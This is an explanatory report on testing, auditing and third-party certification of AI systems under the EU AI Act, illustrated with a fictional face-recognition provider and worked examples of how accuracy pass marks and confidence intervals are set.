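# Testing and third-party certification of AI systems before release

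## What testing, auditing, certification and accreditation mean

Conformity assessment means showing, by whatever method, that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Makers of lifts, toys, pressure equipment and medical devices have done it before sale for decades, and some medical devices now contain artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends the practice to AI systems in their own right. The Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to show before sale that the systems meet set requirements. A provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. High-risk systems are those in categories subject to the Act's main safety and rights requirements. The provider's own assessment is enough for some of these systems, but an outside body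 has to confirm it for others. Outside the Act, companies buy certificates voluntarily, governments test the most capable general-purpose models before release, and American legislators have begun to write rules for independent AI auditors.

The vocabulary of testing and certification is older than its use for AI. Most of it comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly, and its core began as a short list of terms for certifying manufactured goods. People who write about AI often use the same words in other senses, so this section explains each term.

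Suppose a fictional company called Tarnwick sells face recognition software to private venues. A concert hall films everyone who enters, and the software compares each face with the hall's watch list, which has photographs of people it has banned. When the software finds a close enough match, it alerts a guard, who decides what to do. Under the definitions in *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of that part of the AI Act, this is a remote biometric identification system because it identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. The hall counts as a "publicly accessible space" even though it is privately owned and visitors need a ticket. Tarnwick is the provider, and the hall is the deployer because it uses the software.

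Tarnwick has tested its software and likes the results. The hall's managers would like something better than Tarnwick's word for it.

### From a measurement to a certificate

Testing is the narrowest of the activities. ISO/IEC define it as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. A laboratory might play Tarnwick's software several hours of film in which volunteers walk past a camera, some of them on the list and some not, and count the people it missed and the strangers it flagged. The product of a test is a measurement, together with the conditions that held when the laboratory made it. A measurement is neither good nor bad until someone compares it with a requirement, much as a laboratory can report the level of a substance in a patient's blood and leave the treatment to the doctor. (The blood test is the stock example in ISO's *Conformity assessment*,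 a web page for general readers.)

Inspection goes a step further. An inspector examines the object and also issues a finding on whether it conforms to requirements, using professional judgement where those requirements are general rather than detailed. ISO gives the example of regular fire extinguisher checks. At the concert hall, an inspector might check that the cameras hang at the height specified in Tarnwick's instructions and that the guard's screen shows both photographs side by side.

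An audit also ends in findings, but the auditor works mostly by gathering information: reading records, interviewing staff and following one decision through the files. ISO/IEC specify that the requirements must exist before the audit starts, which matters a good deal for AI. Without them, the auditor would not know what information to collect. If Tarnwick has a written rule requiring two people to approve each new version of its software, an auditor can pick a release and look for the two approvals. A missing approval is a nonconformity, which means the auditor records that Tarnwick has not met a requirement and must correct the fault.

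Before a certificate can be issued, someone has to review the measurements and findings from these activities and decide whether they demonstrate that the object meets the requirements. ISO/IEC use the term "attestation" for issuing a statement that the requirements are met. Attestation by an independent body is certification, and the resulting statement is a certificate. Refusal is also an ordinary outcome, since the AI Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating *whether* a system fulfils the requirements, and ISO/IEC likewise note that an assessment can show that it does not. They add that a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself.

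Accreditation applies to the organisations that test or certify. An accreditation body examines a laboratory or certification body and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific assessment activities. Accreditation is in effect a licence limited to those activities, so a body accredited to certify lifts has not shown that it can judge face-matching software.

In conformity assessment, verification confirms that a claim about something past is true, and validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for a stage of development. The AI Act uses the word in a similar way, defining validation data as the data that developers use to evaluate a trained system and tune it. It uses "testing data" only for data used in an independent evaluation before sale. An engineer at Tarnwick who reports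 that the software "passed validation" may therefore mean only that it did well at a stage of development.

### Who is doing the assessing

The credibility of a test can depend heavily on who runs it. Assessors are classified as first, second or third parties according to their relationship to what they assess.

When Tarnwick tests its own software, it is doing first-party assessment. If it then states that the software conforms, that statement is a declaration. Many people call this "self-certification", as does *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a study of software that reads emotions from faces. That phrase contradicts itself in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, because only a third party can certify. An outside consultant who carries out internal audits on Tarnwick's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work.

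Second-party assessment comes from someone with an interest in using the object. The concert hall might borrow the software for a month and try it on its own staff before signing a contract. ISO/IEC also counts regulators as second parties when they enforce consumer protection laws, reasoning that they represent the users' interest. A second party's statement that a product conforms has no special name.

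A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user in the object being assessed. Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, so a certification body that charges Tarnwick a fee is still a third party.

Much of the research literature on AI defines second and third parties differently from ISO/IEC. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) count any auditor under contract to the developer as a second party. They reserve "third party" for those with no contract, such as journalists, academics, civil society groups and regulators. By their definition, the body that Tarnwick pays for a certificate is a second party, and the regulator is a third party rather than a second. They chose this definition because they worry about "audit washing", in which a paid auditor caters to the client.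 That is a fair worry, but a definition cannot settle how paid assessors behave. The rest of this report uses the ISO/IEC definitions because certification bodies and their accreditors work with them.

"Audit" is used even more loosely. Hartmann and colleagues found that some researchers use it for a technical check of compliance, and others for a targeted outside experiment in the tradition of social scientists' field tests for racial discrimination. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology, and "assurance" for work that also covers the developer's processes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, is closer to ISO/IEC. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it, and an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of whether stated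 information is accurate or an organisation meets the applicable standards.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published work on auditing AI systems made of several integrated parts and found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities. Over half of the documents specified no explicit role for an auditor, and about two thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals. The review concluded that most of these "audits" more closely resemble evaluations. So when a company announces that independent experts have audited its AI, that alone does not show that anyone compared the system with requirements set in advance, or that the experts were free of the company's control.

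### The chain from law to market

The parties' work is part of a longer process, which in the EU starts with a law that sets general requirements. For example, the law may require a system to be accurate enough for its purpose, but not mention cameras or faces.

Standards supply the detail behind legal requirements. European standards bodies write some of them at the European Commission's request, and these become harmonised standards once they are cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

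Next, Tarnwick, the provider, compiles its evidence in technical documentation, a file that describes the system's design, data, testing, risks and limits. An outside assessor relies heavily on this file and will usually ask Tarnwick to fill any gaps in it before doing anything else.

The certification body then examines the evidence, and sometimes the system, and decides whether to grant certification. These bodies are often private firms, and one country may have many. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, despite the common phrase "ISO-certified".

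Accreditation bodies oversee certification bodies. Each EU member state has exactly one accreditation body, a non-profit organisation with a government mandate. European Accreditation's *What is accreditation?* explains that there is only one because competition would let certification bodies shop around among accreditation bodies, and accreditation would lose its value as the "last level of control" in the chain. National accreditation bodies must undergo regular re-assessment under a European mutual recognition agreement.

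CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the two main European standards organisations, arranges much of this into five levels, with the accreditation body at the top and the object of assessment at the bottom. Each level has its own requirements, so the standards for Tarnwick's software and for the people assessing it are different documents with different readers. The standards for assessors mostly belong to the ISO/IEC 17000 series.

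EU product law adds one more step for assessors. A member state can authorise a certification body, laboratory or inspection body to carry out the assessments this law requires, and the body then becomes a notified body. It is called "notified" because the state officially informs the Commission and the other member states that it has checked and designated the body, as described in *Notification* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator. Accreditation and notification are separate decisions by separate authorities. Accreditation is a technical judgement of competence, and national authorities use it as the basis for notification. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) at Germany's accreditation body, describes accreditation as the preferred way for a notified body to prove its competence.

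The market surveillance authority is last in the chain. It is the public body that polices products already on sale. If Tarnwick's software turns out not to conform, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate it issued, while the authority can have the software itself taken off the market.

### A certificate for what?

Every certificate has an object, the thing to which the requirements apply, and a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers. ISO/IEC allow nearly anything as an object, including a product, a process, a service, a set of data, a design, a claim, a person or an organisation. All of these are found in AI. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists a scheme called CertX that certifies AI applications, and programmes from the engineers' association IEEE and the German testing company TÜV SÜD that certify individuals. Another popular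 certificate, for the standard ISO/IEC 42001, covers a management system, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this certificate attests to a documented, audited process for handling AI risks, not to the safety, lawfulness or fairness of any particular system.

"Certified AI" is therefore an incomplete phrase. Tarnwick could put it in a brochure on the strength of any of the following.

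| Object of the certificate | What the concert hall can conclude | What it cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2 of the software, for indoor entrances | This version met the stated requirements for this use | How version 4.3 performs, or how 4.2 performs at an open-air festival |
| Tarnwick's management system | Tarnwick has audited procedures for finding and treating risks | That any given product works well |
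| The laboratory that tested the software (an accreditation certificate) | The laboratory is competent at this kind of test | That the software did well in it |
| An engineer on Tarnwick's staff | The engineer met a scheme's requirements for individuals | Anything much about the software |

The meaning of "for this use" in the first row depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use, users and conditions the provider says it is for. Under the AI Act, an assessor looks for this purpose in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If Tarnwick's documentation describes a tool for well-lit doorways but its salespeople promise results in dark car parks, both descriptions count.

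### Why AI fits the framework badly

For many factory-made products, an assessor can examine one specimen, and the manufacturer then has to keep the rest of production in line with it. Copies of software are identical, so with AI the difficulty is in assessing the specimen itself.

Tarnwick's software learned to match faces from examples, not from rules that someone wrote down. Training adjusted its internal numbers until it matched the examples well, but an assessor cannot work out from those numbers how it will treat a face it has never processed. Testing helps, but CEN-CENELEC note that nobody can test even ordinary software exhaustively. They say this is why notified bodies dealing with medical software came to expect an assessment of how the manufacturer develops and monitors its products, in addition to any check of the product. Jacobs and colleagues make the argument more strongly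 for AI. They call an examination of the product alone "inconclusive" for systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque, because it also matters how the organisation responds when behaviour changes or something unforeseen happens.

Behaviour also depends on surroundings. Tarnwick tested the face-matching model on sharp, front-facing photographs, and the same model will probably have a different error rate if the hall mounts its cameras too high and half the audience wears hats. The outcome for a visitor also depends on how close a match must be before the software raises an alert, and on whether a tired guard looks properly at the two photographs. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a part in isolation as if that were enough to judge the whole. They are writing about the most capable general-purpose models, but the same mistake is easy to make with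 a doorway camera.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", as developers adjust models and the software around them and as users change their habits. Conformity assessment can address such changes through what ISO/IEC call surveillance, the systematic repetition of assessment activities to keep a certificate valid. The AI Act uses the concept of a substantial modification, a change to a released system that was not foreseen in its original assessment and that affects its compliance or its intended purpose. Under both approaches, someone must still judge which changes matter. If Tarnwick replaces its face-matching model in March to reduce false alerts, the certificate from January still describes the January version, and the hall may have installed the new one overnight.

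## Which AI systems need an outside assessment before sale in the EU

Most kinds of high-risk AI system do not need a notified body's approval before they go on sale in the EU. The AI Act lists eight areas of use as high-risk, and in seven of them, including recruitment and education, the provider assesses its own system. Notified bodies assess biometric systems, such as Tarnwick's face recognition software, and AI in some products that other safety laws regulate, but a provider that follows the right standards can often do without this outside assessment.

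Article 43 of the AI Act contains the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the article's paragraph on regulated products in July 2026, before the Act's rules for high-risk systems had begun to apply.

### The route through Article 43

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 43* contains most of the current rules, and the Omnibus contains the rest. The provider applies them by answering a series of questions.

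1. Does a product safety law listed in the Act's Annex I cover the system, as a product in its own right or as a safety component of one, and does that law require an outside assessment of the product? If not, go to question 3.
2. Is that law in Section A or Section B of Annex I? Under Section A, which includes toys, lifts and medical devices, the provider follows the product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added to it. Under Section B, which includes vehicles, aircraft and now machinery, Article 43 does not apply and the sector's own rules govern.
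3. Does Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, include this one? If not, the system is not high-risk and needs no conformity assessment.
4. Is the use biometric? If not, the provider must use internal control, which means that it assesses its own system and declares that it conforms.
5. Has the provider fully applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the EU adopts itself, covering the Act's requirements? If so, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. If not, it must go to a notified body.

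Some systems fall into two categories. For example, a medical device that reads patients' emotions is also a biometric system, and under the Omnibus its maker follows the medical device procedure. Some systems on the Annex III list are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk, for example because they do only a narrow procedural task. Their providers must document that judgement and register the system.

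Tarnwick reaches question 5 because Annex III lists remote biometric identification as a biometric use, along with sorting people into categories by their biometric data and recognising their emotions. A provider that applies only part of a harmonised standard cannot choose between an internal assessment and a notified body. If the EU published the standard with a restriction, the notified body has to assess only the restricted part.

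For now, the choice is not available in practice. The harmonised standards for the AI Act were still unfinished when Jacobs and colleagues wrote their study of Article 43, and legislators gave the delay as a reason for postponing the rules. Without harmonised standards or common specifications, Tarnwick would need a notified body. With them, it could avoid an outside assessment by complying in full. No use on the Annex III list therefore needs an outside assessment in all circumstances.

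Tarnwick may normally choose any notified body. But if it wants to supply the same software to a police force or an immigration authority, and the notified-body procedure applies, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Under the Act, providers must repeat the procedure after a substantial modification, even if the modified system stays with its current user. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

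### Why most providers assess themselves

*Recital 125*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble reproduced by the European Commission, explains why legislators relied so heavily on providers to assess their own systems. Legislators accepted that the complexity and risks of high-risk AI made it important to develop outside assessment. But professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, and these systems posed different kinds of risk. Legislators therefore decided that, "at least in an initial phase", biometric systems would be the only ones unrelated to products to need outside assessment.

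This is a judgement about the certifiers' expertise, and does not imply that recruitment software is less dangerous than face-matching software. A firm that has certified lifts for forty years may not know how to test whether a program that ranks job applicants marks down women who took a career break.

Article 43 lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to the other seven areas without a new act of parliament. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies, whose capacity is scarce, could handle the extra work.

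Jacobs and colleagues also object that internal control doesn't require repeat outside audits. A notified body returns to audit a biometric provider's quality management system, the documented procedures by which the company designs, tests and corrects its products. Under internal control, the provider checks those procedures itself, once. The Omnibus did not change this. A recruitment tool can get worse for years while its provider's original declaration stays on file. The provider must monitor the tool after sale, but no notified body checks that it does.

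### AI inside regulated products

A product law makes an AI system high-risk only when both conditions in question 1 hold. Whether a system is a safety component can depend on what happens when it fails. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. It is a safety component if a fault could cause carbon monoxide to form. AI that only learns when the household likes the heating on is not a safety component, because a failure would just leave the home cold or raise the bill.

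The draft dates from May 2026, before the Omnibus, but the example still applies. The amended definition, reproduced online in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The condition about outside assessment is harder to apply. Most EU product laws take their assessment procedures from a common set of modules, lettered A to H. Module A is internal control by the manufacturer. In module B a notified body examines the design, and another module then covers production. In module H the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system, and a variant called H1 adds an examination of the design. Several laws, including those on toys and radio equipment, require a notified body for certain products unless the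 manufacturer has applied harmonised standards, in which case module A is enough. It is not obvious whether such a law "requires" an outside assessment.

On a literal reading, AI in products whose makers take the standards route would not be high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argued against that reading because Article 43 has a special rule for makers of high-risk products who take that route, and the rule would have no purpose if taking the route meant the product was not high-risk. The European Commission reached the same conclusion in its draft guidelines, and the wording of the Omnibus is consistent with it.

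A toy robot whose AI stops its motor when a child's fingers come close is still high-risk and has to meet all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Its maker may still be able to assess the robot itself under module A, but only if it has applied harmonised standards for toys and also harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements. The European Union added a sentence in the Omnibus confirming that manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment only because their product contains high-risk AI. Buyers therefore can't tell from the high-risk classification alone whether an outside body checked the product.

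### Products that escape the high-risk class

In a study published in July 2026, Jacobs and colleagues tabulated which procedures the product laws in Section A allow for which products, down to individual classes of boat and protective equipment. They found that every module is used somewhere. H1, the module most like the AI Act's own notified-body procedure, appeared only in the laws on lifts and cableways.

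Their first criticism is that the Act borrows its risk classes from laws mostly written before AI was considered. If a type of product is treated under these laws as safe enough for its maker to assess alone, AI that controls the product's safety is not classed as high-risk, even where the AI is what makes the product dangerous. According to the Act's preamble, AI can bring risks that sector laws do not address, yet the classification rule does not account for them. The Machinery Regulation partly makes up for this by requiring outside assessment where a machine's safety functions rely on "self-evolving" machine learning. Most of the other product laws have no similar requirement.

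The problem is worst for custom-made medical devices. Medical device law sorts products into classes by risk, with class III the highest, and normally requires outside assessment for the higher classes. It exempts custom-made devices from this requirement, except for class III implants. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, where a wrong decision could kill the patient. This software is in class III but is not an implant, so no notified body has to assess it. Its AI is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, and the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight do not apply.

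Medical device law has other safeguards for such products, and a device made for one patient cannot harm thousands. Still, the waiver was written for a different purpose, and Jacobs and colleagues are probably right that legislators did not intend this result. Jacobs and colleagues expect the gap to matter more as AI makes personalised treatment easier. The Omnibus does not close the gap, and the amended Act narrows the high-risk class slightly further because it now disregards outside assessments that a product law requires solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

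### Checking the product or the organisation

The other main criticism is about products that do go to a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues want assessors to examine both the AI system and the organisation behind it, but the 2024 wording of Article 43 guaranteed only an examination of the system. A boat builder, for example, could choose module B followed by module C, and no outsider would audit how the company monitored or corrected its software.

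The remedy the Commission proposed in 2025 made the audit of the quality management system compulsory but deleted the sentence that guaranteed an examination of the AI system's technical documentation. Under module H, a notified body could then have approved the company's procedures without assessing the AI itself. Jacobs and colleagues warned about this in a paper accepted for publication in March 2026, four months before the Omnibus became law. The final text keeps both the audit and the examination.

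| Wording of Article 43(3) | Does a notified body examine the AI system's documentation? | Does it audit the quality management system? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Yes | Only if the product law's procedure includes it |
| Commission's proposal of 2025 | Only if the product law's procedure includes it | Yes |
| Digital Omnibus as adopted in 2026 | Yes | Yes, with later surveillance |

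For Section A products that go to a notified body, the Omnibus therefore addresses both forms of the criticism. Notified bodies already working under those product laws may also assess compliance with the AI requirements, if their authorities have checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

It is unclear how the audit provisions apply to a toy maker using module A. The new paragraph applies them to high-risk AI in Section A products generally, but they are written for cases where a notified body is involved, and this toy maker has none. The more likely reading is that the toy maker checks both its robot and its own procedures, because the same paragraph preserves the standards route.

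The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to identify cases where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. It may then limit the Act's requirements, including those on quality management, for the products that law covers. How much the new audits will cover depends partly on how much the Commission uses this power.

### Machinery and vehicles

Legislators moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. An AI system that stops a factory robot when a worker steps too close can still be classified as high-risk, but its maker no longer follows Article 43. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Omnibus, the Commission must instead write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including those on quality management and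 monitoring after sale, and apply by 2 August 2028.

The move may revive the problem that the Omnibus solved elsewhere. Tables by Jacobs and colleagues show that the maker of a machine in the strictest category can choose among three procedures. A notified body can examine the design (module B, followed by C), verify each finished machine (module G) or audit the company's quality system (module H). The first two do not require an audit of the company, and module H alone does not guarantee that the AI is examined. The double check in the new Article 43(3) covers only Section A, and the Omnibus did not change the machinery procedures. The criticism will therefore still apply to machinery unless the Commission's new requirements give notified bodies a reason to examine both the company and the AI.

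Cars and other vehicles were in Section B from the start. They have their own approval rules, but no procedure yet assesses their AI against the AI Act's requirements. Legislators expect the sector laws to include equivalent requirements "in due course", but Jacobs and colleagues found no timetable. For aviation, the Omnibus widens the range of future rules in which the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account.

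### The AI Office and the new dates

The Omnibus also changed who arranges some of the outside assessments. Under Article 75, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, will be the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The Office will also be the sole supervisor of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

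When an AI system built on its provider's own general-purpose model needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it. This should apply almost only to biometric systems, since the other Annex III uses need only internal control. A company that builds an emotion recognition tool on its own model, for example, would apply to the Commission, which must entrust the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs it badly. The provider apparently can no longer choose its assessor, but it must still pay the notified body directly.

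None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the standards and the national authorities were not ready. They will now apply to those uses, including Tarnwick's, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in the products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. One lawful sale is enough to qualify for this exemption, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the preamble. If Tarnwick sells a single copy of version 4.2 in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies to private venues for years without any conformity assessment. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

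## What the tests measure and how a pass mark is set

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Unlike China's rules for generative AI services, it does not set numerical pass marks. Providers therefore choose their own pass marks, or acceptance criteria, and have to defend them to whoever assesses the system.

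Engineers use "accuracy" to mean the share of all answers that are right. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the Commission uses it more broadly, to mean a system's capability to do its job. They argue that whether a system passes depends on which errors the tester counts and how heavily, what data the test uses and where the pass mark lies. Each choice involves a judgement about who should bear the harm when the system is wrong. A European standard on accuracy is in preparation, but they expect it to prescribe procedures and leave these judgements to providers.

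### From the purpose to the risks

A test programme starts with the system's intended purpose, because errors can't be defined without it. Tarnwick writes that version 4.2 compares faces at well-lit indoor entrances with a watch list of up to 500 people and alerts the venue's guards.

The risk analysis comes next. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Tarnwick lists two obvious risks. The software may miss a man the hall banned for assaulting an usher, or it may flag a stranger, whom a guard then stops in front of a queue. For foreseeable misuse, Tarnwick adds that a venue might load blurred photographs or guards might eject people without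 looking at the screen.

Such an analysis should anticipate harms like those at the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the chain's stores used face recognition to spot alleged shoplifters. Staff confronted customers over bad matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

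Tarnwick can turn each risk into a testable requirement, such as a limit on the share of strangers the software flags. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so no test of the software will show whether the hall was right to ban someone.

### Choosing what to count

Every person who walks past the camera is either on the watch list or not, and the software either raises an alert or stays silent. This gives two error rates:

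False negative rate = listed people missed ÷ all listed people who walked past

False positive rate = strangers flagged ÷ all strangers who walked past

The rate of correct identification is 100% minus the false negative rate. For simplicity, an alert that names the wrong person on the list counts as a miss. Laboratories that test face recognition use much the same measures. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, a March 2026 test by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, reports a "true positive identification rate" for people on the watch list and a "false positive identification rate" for everyone else.

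Combining the two errors into one figure can be very misleading. If 20,000 people visit the hall in a day and ten of them are on the list, software that never raises an alert is correct for 99.95% of visitors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could score about as well by always answering "no cancer".

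More sophisticated summaries can also obscure how a system will perform in use. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, gives the example of a fictional provider whose system detects false reports to the police. The provider chooses the "area under the ROC curve", the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen false report higher than a randomly chosen true one. This figure describes performance across all possible cut-off scores, but police officers would use only one. The provider sensibly adds a table showing each type of error.

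Tarnwick's software also has a cut-off, called the match threshold, which is how similar two faces must be for the software to send an alert. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Tarnwick must settle on one threshold before the test. Otherwise it could report the correct identifications from one setting and the false alarms from another.

### Setting the pass mark

Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The word "prior" matters because a developer who already knows the score can nearly always find a reason to call it good enough.

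How well people do the same job is a natural starting point for setting a pass mark, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that it does not settle much. The comparison could be with an average dermatologist or the best one, and the right pass mark also depends on the system's role. Software that replaces a specialist's yearly check-up of high-risk patients should do better than the specialist, while software that supports a general practitioner might be useful with a lower score.

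Suppose Tarnwick sets the pass mark at 95% correct identification. It recruits volunteers, puts their photographs on a watch list and films them walking past a camera 500 times. The software identifies them correctly 480 times, or 96%. That is above the pass mark, but another 500 walks might have given 94% or 98%. Tarnwick therefore requires the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to be at least 95%. Over many repeated tests, a method for calculating 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

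The Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions, and it behaves better near 0% and 100% than the simplest textbook formula. With observed proportion p, number of trials n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

For p = 0.96 and n = 500, the lower end is (0.9638 − 0.0176) ÷ 1.0077, or about 93.9%, so Tarnwick fails. It would narrowly pass with the same score on 2,000 trials.

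| Correct identifications | Score | 95% Wilson interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 of 500 | 96% | 93.9% to 97.4% | Fail |
| 485 of 500 | 97% | 95.1% to 98.2% | Pass |
| 1,919 of 2,000 | 95.95% | 94.99% to 96.7% | Fail |
| 1,920 of 2,000 | 96% | 95.05% to 96.8% | Pass |

This criterion protects the hall but puts Tarnwick at a disadvantage. A system whose true rate is exactly 95% would pass the 2,000-trial test only about 2% of the time. But a system whose true rate is 96%, which should pass, has only about an even chance. Increasing the test to 5,000 trials would raise the second system's chance to about 92%, so a provider that is confident in its product has a reason to pay for a bigger test.

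Repeating the test weakens this protection. If Tarnwick runs the 2,000-trial test on ten versions that all have a true rate of 95%, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one passes by luck. An assessor who receives only the successful report can't tell that this has happened. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, the Act's list of what technical documentation must contain, is therefore important because it includes test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible.

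### When nothing goes wrong

Tarnwick's other criterion is a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%. If Tarnwick films 1,000 strangers and the software flags none of them, it still has to work out how high the true rate could be, because that rate is probably not zero.

If the true false-alarm rate is f, the probability of no false alarms among n strangers is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", if there are no failures in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For Tarnwick's 1,000 strangers, the bound is 0.3%, three times its limit. To show with the same confidence that its rate is within the limit, Tarnwick needs about 3,000 strangers and no false alarms.

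A system with a true false-alarm rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the maximum allowed, would still flag at least one of 3,000 strangers, and so fail, about 45% of the time. With one false alarm, the upper bound on the rate rises to roughly 4.7/n, where n is the number of strangers tested, so a test that allows one false alarm would need about 4,700 strangers.

Even when a system meets the limit, most of its alerts may be wrong, and guards may learn to ignore them. With 20,000 visitors a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means about 20 false alarms. If ten banned people come that day, the software should catch nine or ten of them, and about two thirds of the alerts will be wrong. If only one comes, about 20 of the 21 alerts will be wrong.

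Two facial recognition deployments by British police show that, at the same false positive rate, the share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on who walks past. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 (99.5%) were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The false positive rate was 0.0003%. In 2026 the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*. That is also a false positive rate of 0.0003%.

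The station figures also can't show whether the software missed anyone, because nobody knows how many people on the list passed through. Tarnwick needs volunteers because the tester can measure misses only with people known to be present.

### Who is in the test

The test set must be separate from the data Tarnwick used to build the software. AESIA advises against using any information from test data to adjust a model, because this inflates the results. In its police example, the provider computes a digital fingerprint of each report's text and uses it to make sure no report appears in both sets. This works for exact copies, but a cropped photograph has a different fingerprint from the original, so Tarnwick should separate its data by person and keep anyone whose face was used in training out of the test. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend considering the same step for skin images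 when several come from one patient.

Testing the same volunteers repeatedly causes a subtler problem. The Wilson formula assumes independent trials, but if the software misses a volunteer once, it will probably miss that person again. Suppose Tarnwick's 2,000 walks came from 100 volunteers walking 20 times each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results for the same person. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 690 independent walks. The lower end of the interval then falls to 94.3%, so Tarnwick fails instead of narrowly passing.

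Another way to allow for this is bootstrapping, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe as the most common approach in machine learning. The tester draws many new samples from the existing test data and sees how much the score varies between them. For the correction to work, Tarnwick would have to resample by volunteer, keeping each person's walks together. Resampling can't add kinds of people who were missing from the original test.

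### Small groups need large samples

An overall score can hide poor accuracy for one group. If the software correctly identifies only 77% of a group that makes up a twentieth of the volunteers, but 97% of the other volunteers, its overall score is still 96%. Annex IV therefore requires the technical documentation to give the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used.

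A group that accounts for a twentieth of 2,000 trials has only 100. If the software scores 96% on those, the Wilson interval runs from 90.2% to 98.4%, and Tarnwick cannot show that it meets the 95% mark for that group. Even 99 out of 100 would fail, because the interval's lower end would be 94.6%. To pass with a score of 96%, every group needs about 2,000 trials of its own, however small its share of the hall's audience. Tarnwick can recruit more people from small groups, but it must then weight the overall score to match the expected audience.

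A test set may also include enough women and enough Black people but very few Black women. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that common ways of balancing a test set can preserve the proportions for each characteristic while distorting those for combinations of characteristics.

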